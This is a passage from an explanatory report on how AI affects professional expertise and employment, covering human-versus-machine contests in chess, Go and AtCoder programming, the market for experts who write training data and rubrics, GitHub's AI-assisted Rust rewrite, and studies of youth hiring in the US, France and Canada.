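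Legal Futures' *The future may be blended* raises the more serious objection that lawyers have worked hard to stop the process at the systematised stage, where they benefit from it. Autor and Thompson's model suggests why. Software that fills in forms inside a law firm removes the lawyer's simpler tasks and leaves those that need scarce expertise, as accounting software did for bookkeepers. But once clients can buy the result without a lawyer, the lawyer's expertise in that kind of work is no longer scarce. Susskind's stages may describe what technology allows, but a profession that controls the software or the licences can delay the last stage.

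### What the model predicts for AI

Before generative AI, software mostly took over professionals' simpler tasks, such as filing, data entry and standard reports. This made many professionals' remaining expertise more valuable. AI could instead take over some of their most expert tasks.

Autor and Thompson use medical diagnosis as an example. Their model predicts that if AI could diagnose complex conditions, doctors' pay might fall because others could also do this work. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have less training, could take on more of it and earn more. Patients in rural areas that struggle to attract specialists might get better care. More people would do the work, but many doctors would lose some of the return on their long training.

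This prediction holds only if people are still needed for the rest of the job. If AI could also examine, treat and reassure the patient, doctors would be more like telephone operators than stock clerks. The prediction also depends on the law. Autor and Thompson expect medical associations to try to stop other staff from taking over diagnosis. London's experience suggests that patients might then go to a less regulated service, if the law allowed one.

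The same tool can also affect members of one profession differently. Writing routine code is a simple task that takes a senior software engineer's time away from design, so handing it to AI should raise the engineer's pay. But routine coding is the main expertise a junior engineer offers, so Autor and Thompson predict lower starting pay, though perhaps more jobs, as people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills enter the field. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites early evidence from job advertisements in 39 countries that pay is slightly higher where AI could do a job's lower-skill tasks, which fits the prediction that automating simpler tasks raises pay.

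Easier entry need not lower pay. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, describe a race between productivity and scarcity: AI lets more people into an occupation, which pushes pay down, but also makes each of them more productive, which can push pay up. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, reports suggestive evidence that the productivity gains will be larger in high-expertise occupations. That would favour professionals, but the evidence rests on predictions of what AI can do, not on measured output.

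The order in which machines take over tasks also matters. In Amazon's warehouses, software first removed much of the thinking from the job, and the company hired huge numbers of people to do the physical work. Amazon now plans to use robots for much of that work too. Autor and Thompson expect that the remaining jobs could become more technical and better paid, but there would be far fewer of them.

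## Contests between people and machines, 1997–2026

Public contests between experts and machines returned in the 1990s, first in board games and later in programming. They are the nearest modern equivalent of John Henry's race against the steam drill, and unlike that race, they left records.

### Chess and Go

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. In May 1997 he lost 3½–2½ to an improved version. The new version examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them by rules that its engineers had refined with help from grandmasters. Kasparov suspected that people had intervened during the match and asked for a rematch, but IBM declined and retired the machine.

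Go took longer because it has far more possible moves and nobody could write good rules for judging a position. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned from records of human games and then improved by playing against itself. In Seoul in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and beat the 2016 version 100–0.

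Lee retired in November 2019, at 36. He told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also been in a dispute with South Korea's professional players' association, so AI may not have been his only reason.

Neither profession ended, and leading players still compete for large prizes. They train with programs that are much stronger than any person. Magnus Carlsen became world chess champion in 2013, years after computers had overtaken people, and is as famous as any champion before him. But chess tournament organisers now search players for hidden devices. In correspondence chess, where players have days to choose a move and may consult computers, nearly all top-level games end in draws.

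### Dębiak's win in 2025

AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, invites some of the world's best competitors to its annual finals in Tokyo. In the algorithm division, contestants write programs that must find exact answers efficiently. In the heuristic division, the problem has too many possible answers for any program to check them all, so contestants try to find the best one they can in the time allowed.

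OpenAI sponsored the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals and also entered a model. The day before the heuristic final, *AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic Announcement* (atcoder_official, 2025) advertised the match as "Humans vs AI". Twelve people took part, receiving one problem at 9 a.m. on 16 July with ten hours to work on it.

In AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025), contestants had to send robots to their destinations on a 30-by-30 grid with as few commands as possible. A command could move one robot or a whole group, and contestants could add walls before the robots set off. Robots could block one another, so a good move for one could make the overall plan worse. Contestants could use any programming language available on the site and submit as often as they liked, at least five minutes apart.

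AtCoder gave all contestants identical hardware, according to heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). The contest may still have been unequal, because it is unclear how much computing power OpenAI's model used to write its programs. The model worked for the full ten hours without human help, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, and led for much of that time.

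Przemysław Dębiak, a 42-year-old Polish programmer known online as Psyho, overtook it near the end. He had once worked at OpenAI, where he helped train a program that played the video game Dota 2. The South Korean journalist Hong (2026), in *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'*, explains how he won. Dębiak thought that designing the groups, routes and walls together would take more than ten hours. He put all the robots in one group, sent them along a fixed route and had his program improve only the walls' positions. Any robots that missed their destinations moved individually at the end. A simple method was quick to test, so he would lose little time if it turned out to be wrong.

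Dębiak beat OpenAI's model by about 9.5 per cent, scoring 1,812,272,558,909 points to its 1,654,675,725,406, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). 3DTested's *Human programmer beats OpenAI's custom AI in 10-hour marathon* (2025) called the result "a human John Henry moment". Dębiak wrote that humanity had prevailed "(for now!)" and that he was "completely exhausted" after sleeping about ten hours in three days. The prize was 500,000 yen (about €2,900).

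The size of Dębiak's lead over the model depended on how many test cases were used. It was 5.5 per cent in the provisional results and grew to 9.5 per cent only when AtCoder ran the programs on more cases. Dębiak said it was easy to imagine a different problem on which people would be far behind. The model beat the other 11 finalists.

### "Humanity surrenders"

In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, and a Google model solved ten, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2025).

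That December, an AI agent built by the Japanese company Sakana AI won a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people. Contestants had to plan production in a factory where some machines made apples and others made more machines. The agent used simulated annealing, a technique many contestants know, which makes random changes to a plan, keeps the ones that improve it, and sometimes accepts a worse plan to avoid getting stuck. The agent also rebuilt large parts of its plan at once, and valued machines that were not yet running as if they were. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be difficult for AI and was stunned by the result, though he still thought people had reasoned better about one part of the problem.

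OpenAI sponsored the AtCoder finals again in July 2026 and entered both divisions. The heuristic contest now lasted two days. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), contestants could not submit between ten at night and eight in the morning, which gave the finalists a chance to sleep. First prize had doubled to a million yen, and a winner who also beat the AI would receive another 600,000 yen, the Humanity Prevails Award.

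The organisers of a world coding competition chose a heuristic problem that they hoped would favour people, but in Dębiak's words OpenAI "completely demolished human competitors". In Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), he guesses that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

The algorithm contest took place the next day and lasted seven hours. A year earlier, OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter this division. Now its system solved all five problems. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists the points for each problem, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports who solved what:

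| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | Human finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Solved quickly | Solved |
| B | 900 | Solved quickly | Solved |
| C | 1,500 | Solved quickly | Nobody solved it |
| D | 2,500 | Solved after about three hours | Solved |
| E | 2,500 | Solved last | Nobody solved it |

OpenAI scored 8,300 points and the best human scored 4,300, the total for problems A, B and D. OpenAI's system had no internet access. It combined a model similar to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, with software that let it use more computing power on each problem. Borys Minaiev, a former programming champion who works at OpenAI, said the company could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. At the award ceremony, the organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards.

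Nvidia, like OpenAI, reached this level. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reports that a specially trained version of Nvidia's Nemotron model scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. The model had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students, the best of whom scored 498.27.

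### What a contest measures

These results show that AI can solve hard, clearly stated programming problems better than the best people. OpenAI's sponsorship of the event is not a good reason to doubt the scores, because AtCoder set the problems and marked the answers. OpenAI did gain publicity from the event, and it could stay out of the algorithm division until it had a system good enough to enter.

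The choice of problem affects the result more. Problem C was worth fewer points than D, presumably because AtCoder expected people to find it easier. Yet no human finalist solved C, and OpenAI's system did so with little trouble. The system was stuck on D for hours, though at least one person solved it. A contest of problems like D would have been much closer. The organisers' attempt to favour people in the heuristic division also shows how hard it has become to predict which problems will be difficult for AI.

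Every contest problem also specifies in advance what the program should do and how it will be scored, but much of a programmer's paid work is finding out what a customer needs. According to Hong, Dębiak expects people to keep this part of the job even if AI writes all the code. He may be right, but the contests did not test this, so neither his win nor the later defeats are evidence for it.

Contests also penalize mistakes lightly. In the algorithm division, contestants learned during the contest whether a solution was correct, and each wrong attempt added five minutes to a time penalty used only to break ties. A bank that installs faulty payment software, by contrast, could lose a great deal of money before anyone notices.

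A single victory is also weak evidence of reliability. Sakana AI acknowledged that its agent had entered AtCoder's heuristic contests many times before its first win, and that its overall results gave it a rating equal to 66th place among active users. That rating is still excellent, and it would matter more than the win to an employer who needs a good answer every week.

Official rankings also don't include the cost of each answer. Sakana AI's agent made 4,773 calls to models from OpenAI and Google during its winning contest and spent about $1,300, or $325 for each hour of the contest, which is more than most programmers earn. That might still be worth the price to a factory that would use the resulting schedule for years, unless its existing schedule was nearly as good.

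Ginsburg reports that a small version of Nemotron scored 130 points on the 2025 olympiad problems. Special training on programming problems raised the score to 291. With a procedure that used more computing power to repeatedly write, test and revise many different solutions, the model reached 468, enough for a gold medal. A high score may therefore depend as much on an expensive procedure as on the model, and a customer who buys only the model may not get the same performance.

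The people in these contests were not working normally either. Dębiak could not have kept up his pace for a working week, just as Taylor's pig-iron loaders could not have kept up their top speed all day. Most employers also don't need one of the 12 best programmers in the world. When OpenAI's model came second in 2025, the headlines were about Dębiak, who beat it, but its results against the other 11 finalists were more informative for someone deciding whether to hire a programmer or buy software.

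### Why a narrow win soon goes out of date

Organisers rarely stage a contest whose result everyone can predict. It is hard to find a sponsor for a machine that is hopeless at the task, or a challenger for one that is far ahead, so most famous contests take place when the machine is about as good as the best people. If the machine is improving quickly and people are not, a narrow human win suggests that the machine will probably soon be ahead.

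Kasparov won one match and lost the next 15 months later, and Dębiak's win came a year before the two defeats. By Nelson's dates, hand drillers lost their chance against the steam drill within about nine years. In 2025 Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests, said that OpenAI's model "fell short of human creativity", according to 3DTested. Five months later he praised Sakana AI's agent for a solution that went beyond what the problem's author had expected. The systems and problems were different, but his first remark was a poor guide to what AI could do by the end of the year.

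How long people can stay competitive with machines varies. The best chess players drew matches with other leading programs in 2002 and 2003, after Deep Blue's victory. A machine may also stop improving before it catches up, and such machines seldom become famous. The 9.5 per cent margin alone therefore could not show what would happen in 2026. The rate of improvement was better evidence. At the informatics olympiad, OpenAI's system rose from the 49th percentile in 2024 to the 98th in 2025, according to The Decoder.

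### Work that people pay to watch

Chess survived as a profession because its audience wants to see people play. A computer can choose better moves, but its games lack the rivalry, nerves and mistakes that spectators follow. Chess expertise is still scarce among people, and the rules keep machines out of the competition. AtCoder can protect its programming contests similarly. It included OpenAI's systems in exhibition matches, and in 2025 it published standings with and without the AI.

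Winning such contests is hardly an occupation, though. Dębiak's 2025 prize would not have supported him for long, and Hong describes competitive programming as a hobby he has had for about 20 years. Nearly all programmers are paid by people who want working software and seldom care who wrote it. Programmers' jobs since 2022 have depended on those customers, and the survival of professional chess is weak evidence of how those jobs have fared.

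An audience does not always protect a performer's job. Theatre musicians played to one every night, but most people had come to see the film. Drilling rock by hand also became a spectator sport. Mining towns in the American West held contests for prize money long after the machine drill arrived, and a few still do, but the mines themselves switched to machines.

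## How AI companies acquire and sell professional knowledge, 2022–2026

AI became so good at programming contests partly because a computer can mark the solutions. Legal briefs and marketing plans can't be marked in the same way, so AI companies that wanted to sell this kind of work needed other ways to acquire what professionals know. Many now pay professionals by the hour to supply it.

### How a language model learns from text

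A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, starts as a program that predicts text. Its developers collect a huge amount of published writing, including textbooks, court judgments, medical papers and computer code. Much of it is under copyright, and some of the owners have sued. The model processes this text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts billions of numerical settings so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability.

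Suppose a textbook contains the sentence "A patient with a fever and a stiff neck may have meningitis." If the model gives "meningitis" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the penalty falls to about 0.7. MYCIN's builders would have written a rule linking the symptoms to the disease. Nobody writes one for the model, but it can keep its penalties low across millions of passages only if its settings capture many such links.

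At this stage the model can continue a text but is not much use as an adviser. If a user types a legal question, it might respond with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers therefore pay people to write good answers to sample questions and train the model on these answers. Other people then rate the model's own answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer.

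AI companies at first hired contractors in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines to rate their models' answers for about $1 an hour, according to Asplund's *LinkedIn for data labelers*. These workers could judge which answer was clearer or more polite, but most had no training in tax law or medicine. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of an American magazine report, says that models trained on these ratings became good at sounding clever but remained unreliable.

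### Automatic tests and scoring guides

Programming was an exception, because a computer can run a piece of code and check the result. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times and a test scores each attempt. Suppose the model writes eight programs and two pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. A common method subtracts the average from each score, so the two passes get +0.75 each and the six failures −0.25 each. Training then strengthens the choices that led to the passes and weakens the others. Nobody has to show the model a solution, so it can find methods that no expert taught it.

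Most professional work has no such test, so AI companies pay experts to write one in the form of a scoring guide, or rubric. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* describes a project in which hundreds of people wrote questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each question, and a detailed checklist of what made that answer ideal. For a letter using a break clause to end a lease early, a simple rubric might look like this:

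- 4 points for citing the right clause
- 3 points for giving the correct notice period
- 2 points for explaining how to deliver the notice
- minus 5 points for inventing a court case

A letter with the right clause and notice period but an invented case would score 2 out of 9. A person or another AI model can apply the rubric to any number of letters, and reinforcement learning can then use the scores as it uses passes and failures in programming. A lawyer can take hours to write one set of question, answer and criteria, but the company can reuse it to score far more letters than the lawyer could mark in the same time.

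### Why examples capture what interviews missed

Knowledge engineers in the 1980s interviewed experts to learn their rules, but the experts often could not state them. *The Paradox of Professional Input* (Ganuthula and Balaraman, 2025) lists three ways professionals now pass their knowledge to AI: demonstrating a task, correcting the machine's attempts, and putting into words something they used to do without thinking. Only the last resembles the earlier interviews. A lawyer who cannot explain why a sentence is too aggressive can still rewrite it, and thousands of such corrections may contain a pattern that no lawyer could describe. Professionals may also train AI unintentionally when they fix its drafts at work, if the software company keeps the changes and trains on them.

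Some tacit knowledge is harder for AI to acquire. Ganuthula and Balaraman, following the sociologist Harry Collins, distinguish knowledge that people pick up by dealing with one another from bodily knowledge, such as a surgeon's touch. They expect AI to acquire much of the first kind but little of the second. The distinction is useful, but they class legal negotiation and advocacy as bodily knowledge, which seems wrong, since lawyers do both mostly in words.

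Rubrics also bring back part of the problem knowledge engineers faced, because an expert has to state the criteria and training rewards only what the rubric covers. The letter about the lease could get full marks and still offend a landlord whose goodwill the client needs.

AI companies also have trouble seeing how work gets done inside other businesses. Frederick Taylor's assistants could watch people work in a workshop, but a bank has little reason to let an AI company watch its employees. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the training-data company Mercor, says AI companies' customers do not want to hand over data that would automate much of their business. The AI companies therefore hire former employees who know how such firms operate, as aggregoctt's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* reports. Some of Mercor's contractors came from Goldman Sachs and McKinsey,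 and Foody has acknowledged that they could give away trade secrets, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*.

### The market for experts' time

Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies. It switched to supplying specialists to produce training data because so many AI developers asked for them, and by 2025 it was worth $10 billion. It has worked for OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that competitors such as Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing also recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors.

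The market has grown quickly. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day in November 2025 and about $2 million by January 2026. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) put the figure at more than $4 million a day in August, spread across 30,000 people, or about $930 a week each. Mercor's average rate in January was $86 an hour (Fortune, 2026). If the rate has not changed much, the average contractor works about 11 hours a week. Some work ten hours and others 40 or more. For many, this is a side job or a way to get by between jobs.

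Typical pay for AI training work is far below the highest offers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports offers of up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for some physicists and $120 for software engineers. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed 4,968 open roles at a median advertised rate of $50 an hour.

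Pay also depends heavily on the platform. These are the highest and lowest platform medians in four fields, from AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*:

| Field | Highest median per hour | Lowest median per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
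| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

These are advertised rates, and the gaps may partly reflect differences in country and seniority. But even among roles open to US residents, the highest-paying platform typically advertises more than four times as much as the lowest-paying one for the same kind of work, so experts' help does not yet have a standard price.

Demand for professional knowledge could last for some time. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that only 924 of the 18,797 tasks in American job descriptions appear in 29 public tests of AI. The tests cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor sells the data that would fill these gaps, so it has a reason to emphasise them. The map also leaves out AI companies' private tests and older ones that models have already mastered, so it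 does not show what AI can or cannot do.

### Contracts and disputes

Mercor's job advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* shows the usual terms. It offers $50 to $60 an hour for 10 to 20 hours a week of writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials. Applicants talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes. Successful applicants become independent contractors, and Mercor can extend, shorten or end the project. In the United States, contractors generally have no right to overtime pay or unemployment insurance.

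A former journalist, whom the magazine report calls Katya, found this work insecure. She had moved into content marketing, lost that work to AI, and then joined a Mercor project that required her to install monitoring software on her computer. She enjoyed the work and began saving for the rent on a flat. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, and the introductory meeting was 45 minutes after she signed.

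Other contractors have complained of intrusive surveillance and of being "treated like cattle", according to Moneywise. In several open cases, workers argue that Mercor controls them as an employer would and has wrongly classified them as contractors. Conditions can be worse in less specialised work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on American data workers, describes low wages, unpaid training and waiting for tasks.

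### Teaching a competitor

Katie Williams, a video editor who rates clips for Mercor, joked to friends that she was "training AI to take my job someday", according to Futurism. Ganuthula and Balaraman likewise argue that professionals who teach their tacit knowledge to an AI system help to end the scarcity that earns them extra pay. They also think that professionals can develop new kinds of expertise, but their paper does not measure what has happened to anyone's pay.

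The usual reply is that one person's refusal changes nothing. Suppose an AI company needs 1,000 lawyers and pays each $20,000, and the finished system lowers the pay of all 100,000 lawyers in the country by $1,000 a year. Lawyers as a group receive $20 million once and lose $100 million every year. But a lawyer who turns down the work gives up $20,000 and still loses $1,000 a year, because someone else will do it. Accepting therefore makes sense for each lawyer, even though the result is bad for lawyers as a whole.

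The reply is a sound defence of people like Katya, who needed the money, but it doesn't show that the teaching is harmless. Organising a refusal would be very difficult. In this example the company needs only one lawyer in a hundred, so if 95 per cent of lawyers refused, it would still have plenty of candidates. It could also hire retired or foreign lawyers, or rely more on published text. Record companies had few alternatives of this kind during the musicians' ban of 1942–44.

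An individual expert has more bargaining power in a very small field. If only ten people understand a certain type of turbine, an AI company may have to pay each of them well. Even then, the expert gets an hourly fee rather than a royalty like the one the musicians won, and so is paid only once, however many customers buy the resulting system.

### What $120,000 bought GitHub

AI companies sell access to their models by subscription or by the token. The customer pays for the computing each job uses and does not have to hire anyone who knows how to do the work. In 2026 the software company GitHub published an unusually detailed example of what this can cost.

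GitHub's Copilot is an AI assistant for programmers. GitHub wanted to rewrite the software that runs Copilot's agents, using Rust, a programming language that produces faster programs. Stephen Toub, a senior Microsoft engineer, directed AI agents that wrote most of the new code, more than 800,000 lines, in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports Toub's estimate that the tokens cost about $120,000, or about 15 cents a line, and that the project took roughly three weeks of his own time.

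Toub thought the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two. At $200,000 per person per year, a team of five would have cost $1 million to $2 million, or about 8 to 17 times the $120,000 GitHub spent on tokens. The real saving was smaller, because the $120,000 leaves out other people's work. Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that Toub's colleagues reviewed the code and built the connections that let other programs use it. GitHub also sells Copilot and benefits from publicity about what Copilot can do.

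Rewriting a program is a favourable case for AI because the old version shows what the new one should do and can be compared with it, which isn't possible when designing a new product. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub replaced its Copilot runtime in 128 separate changes while continuing to release new versions. Nobody read all of the new code.

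Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before AI agents. GitHub might never have hired anyone to do it, so it would also be wrong to count the project as two years' work lost by a team of programmers. Writing Rust became much cheaper, but the company still relied on a very experienced engineer to plan the work and judge the results.

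### How an AI tool affected customer-support agents

The best-known study of AI at work is *Generative AI at Work*, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond first released in 2023. It used records from more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a business software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered small-business owners' technical questions by text chat.

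The company gave an AI tool to about 1,600 of these agents at different times, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The tool's developer had trained a language model on past chats, along with each chat's outcome and whether the agent was a top performer. The tool suggested replies and technical documents, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond compared how agents' work changed after they got the tool with how it changed over the same period for colleagues who did not have it. The company mostly did not choose the agents at random, so the researchers had to assume that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends.

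With the tool, agents resolved about 14 per cent more problems an hour on average, and new and less skilled agents resolved 34 per cent more. Autor notes that these agents reached the level of experienced agents in three months instead of ten. They were also less likely to quit. The best and most experienced agents gained almost nothing. In the version published in 2025, they became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

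Less skilled agents' messages changed the most after they got the tool and became more like those of their skilled colleagues. These agents may simply have been sending its suggestions, which the developer had modelled on top performers. But when the tool stopped working for a while, agents who had used it for longer still did better than before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. They could not have been copying suggestions during these outages, so they had probably learned something from the tool.

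The best agents had supplied the most valuable examples but received little in return. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond ask whether companies should pay workers for these examples. They did not measure the tool's effect on wages, so their study cannot show whether experienced agents lost the extra pay they had earned for their skill.

### Does AI extend expertise or cheapen it?

Autor argues that AI can let more people do work now done by a small elite. His main precedent, which does not involve AI, is the nurse practitioner. Nurse practitioners are nurses with an additional degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only doctors used to do. Their numbers in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median pay was $125,900. Autor thinks AI could help them, and people in many other fields, take on harder decisions.

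Autor does not expect AI to turn anyone into an expert. A homeowner who watches a video about replacing an old fuse box may get an electric shock if their wiring differs from what the video shows, while an electrician might find the same video very useful. Even trained people can use AI badly. Autor cites an experiment in which an AI tool did not make radiologists more accurate, although it was at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of them. They tended to overrule its confident predictions and follow its uncertain ones.

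The customer-support study supports Autor's claim that AI can pass expertise on to less experienced workers. The opposing view is that this only lowers the price of expertise, since an employer has little reason to pay extra for ten years' experience if a newcomer with software does the job as well.

AI can lower the price of expertise and raise other workers' pay at the same time. Suppose ten specialists earn $100 an hour, and AI lets another 20 people, who used to earn $30, do the same work. If everyone now earns $60, the specialists together lose $400 an hour, or 40 per cent of their pay, and the newcomers gain $600. The newcomers' gain depends on customers wanting three times as much of the service, because if demand stays the same, there is still work for only ten people.

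Autor recognises this danger. He fears a future in which "no one is an expert because everyone is an expert", and calls his hopeful version a claim about what is possible, not a forecast. Writing in early 2024, he expected AI mainly to advise and coach people. The support tool worked that way, but GitHub's agents wrote the code themselves. If a company can buy finished work, it doesn't need a newcomer to produce it with AI's help. Autor's hope is more realistic for nurses and electricians, who must work in person and usually need a licence, than for people who only produce text or code.

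## Jobs, pay and training in the professions since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and most studies of AI and employment use that month as their starting point. By late 2026 they covered almost four years of payrolls, hiring records and job advertisements. Most find that companies have hired fewer young people for office jobs that AI can partly do, while people already in those jobs have mostly kept them. The studies differ on how much of the drop in hiring is due to AI.

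### Young workers on American payrolls

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could take over or speed up the tasks involved, and divided them into five groups.

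Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment grew by about 6 per cent across all the jobs in the sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups therefore fell by about 19 per cent relative to the other three.

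That 19 per cent, the study's best-known result, measures how far one group has fallen behind another, not the share of young people's jobs that AI eliminated. Growth in the less exposed occupations made up for most of the fall, and total employment at ages 22 to 25 was down by only 1.9 per cent. But the gap has widened from 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment at ages 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent even in the most exposed occupations.

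Companies produced the gap by hiring less, not by dismissing people. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and that likelihood fell at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones. Nearly the reverse happened with telephone operators, when those already in the job suffered most and younger women found other work.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

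Other changes at about the same time could also explain the weaker employment of young workers in exposed occupations. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Many offices had also moved to remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing otherwise similar occupations. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind employment of the same age group in the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018.

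| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. The occupations most sensitive to them tend to be in fields such as construction, where AI can do little. But the measure of sensitivity is based on earlier rate changes, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

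Over-hiring explains more of the decline, but not the decline in recent years. Leaving out technology firms made the gap only slightly smaller, and leaving out computer occupations hardly changed it. The longer records show that employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, and this correction was more or less complete by November 2022. A return to normal should have stopped there, but the decline continued for more than three years afterward.

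Some argue that new graduates who work remotely learn less and are harder to supervise because they rarely meet their managers. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) reports research suggesting that working from home weakens the incentive to hire young people. Economists Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to payroll records and still found an effect of AI. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements.

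Education is the most serious difficulty. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap. In a second sample of firms, it removes two-thirds of the gap, and the rest could be due to chance. School closures might have left recent graduates less prepared, in which case an effect of the pandemic is being attributed to AI. Or the adjustment might hide a real effect of AI, because language models are good at the written, teachable knowledge that people acquire at university. The payroll data cannot distinguish between the two.

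ADP's customers are also larger than the average American employer. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a government survey. The survey gap is within the margin of error, so it could be zero. The national gap is therefore probably smaller than 19 per cent.

The best reason to think AI is involved is that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks to AI, but not in those where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated the two groups using records of what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do. Where users handed tasks over, young people's employment fell by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation of this kind of use. Higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce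 the difference between the two groups.

### France and Canada

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, examined permanent jobs in France. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the study's main figures for people aged 21 to 29. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires fell by 28 per cent in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, or about 75,000 fewer hires a year, and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. Departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least exposed.

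These two declines nearly cancel out, so total employment barely changes. Suppose an office with 100 young employees used to hire 20 people a year and lose 20. If hires fall by 28 per cent and departures by 23 per cent, the office hires about 14 and loses about 15, so it shrinks by only one person a year despite hiring six fewer people. This may be why Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between companies that used AI intensively and those that did not.

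It also makes cause and effect hard to separate. People may be staying in their jobs because other companies have stopped hiring, and companies may be hiring less because fewer people are leaving. Some of the fall in hiring could come from this loop rather than from AI taking over tasks.

Evidence from Canada is divided. A November 2026 Statistics Canada study found little sign that AI had caused the fall in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026). But Bank of Canada researchers found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations found it increasingly hard to find work. The difference in job-finding rates between the highest and lowest levels of exposure averaged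 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 and reached 13.9 points in 2025 (The Logic). The rates at which people lost or left their jobs were almost the same.

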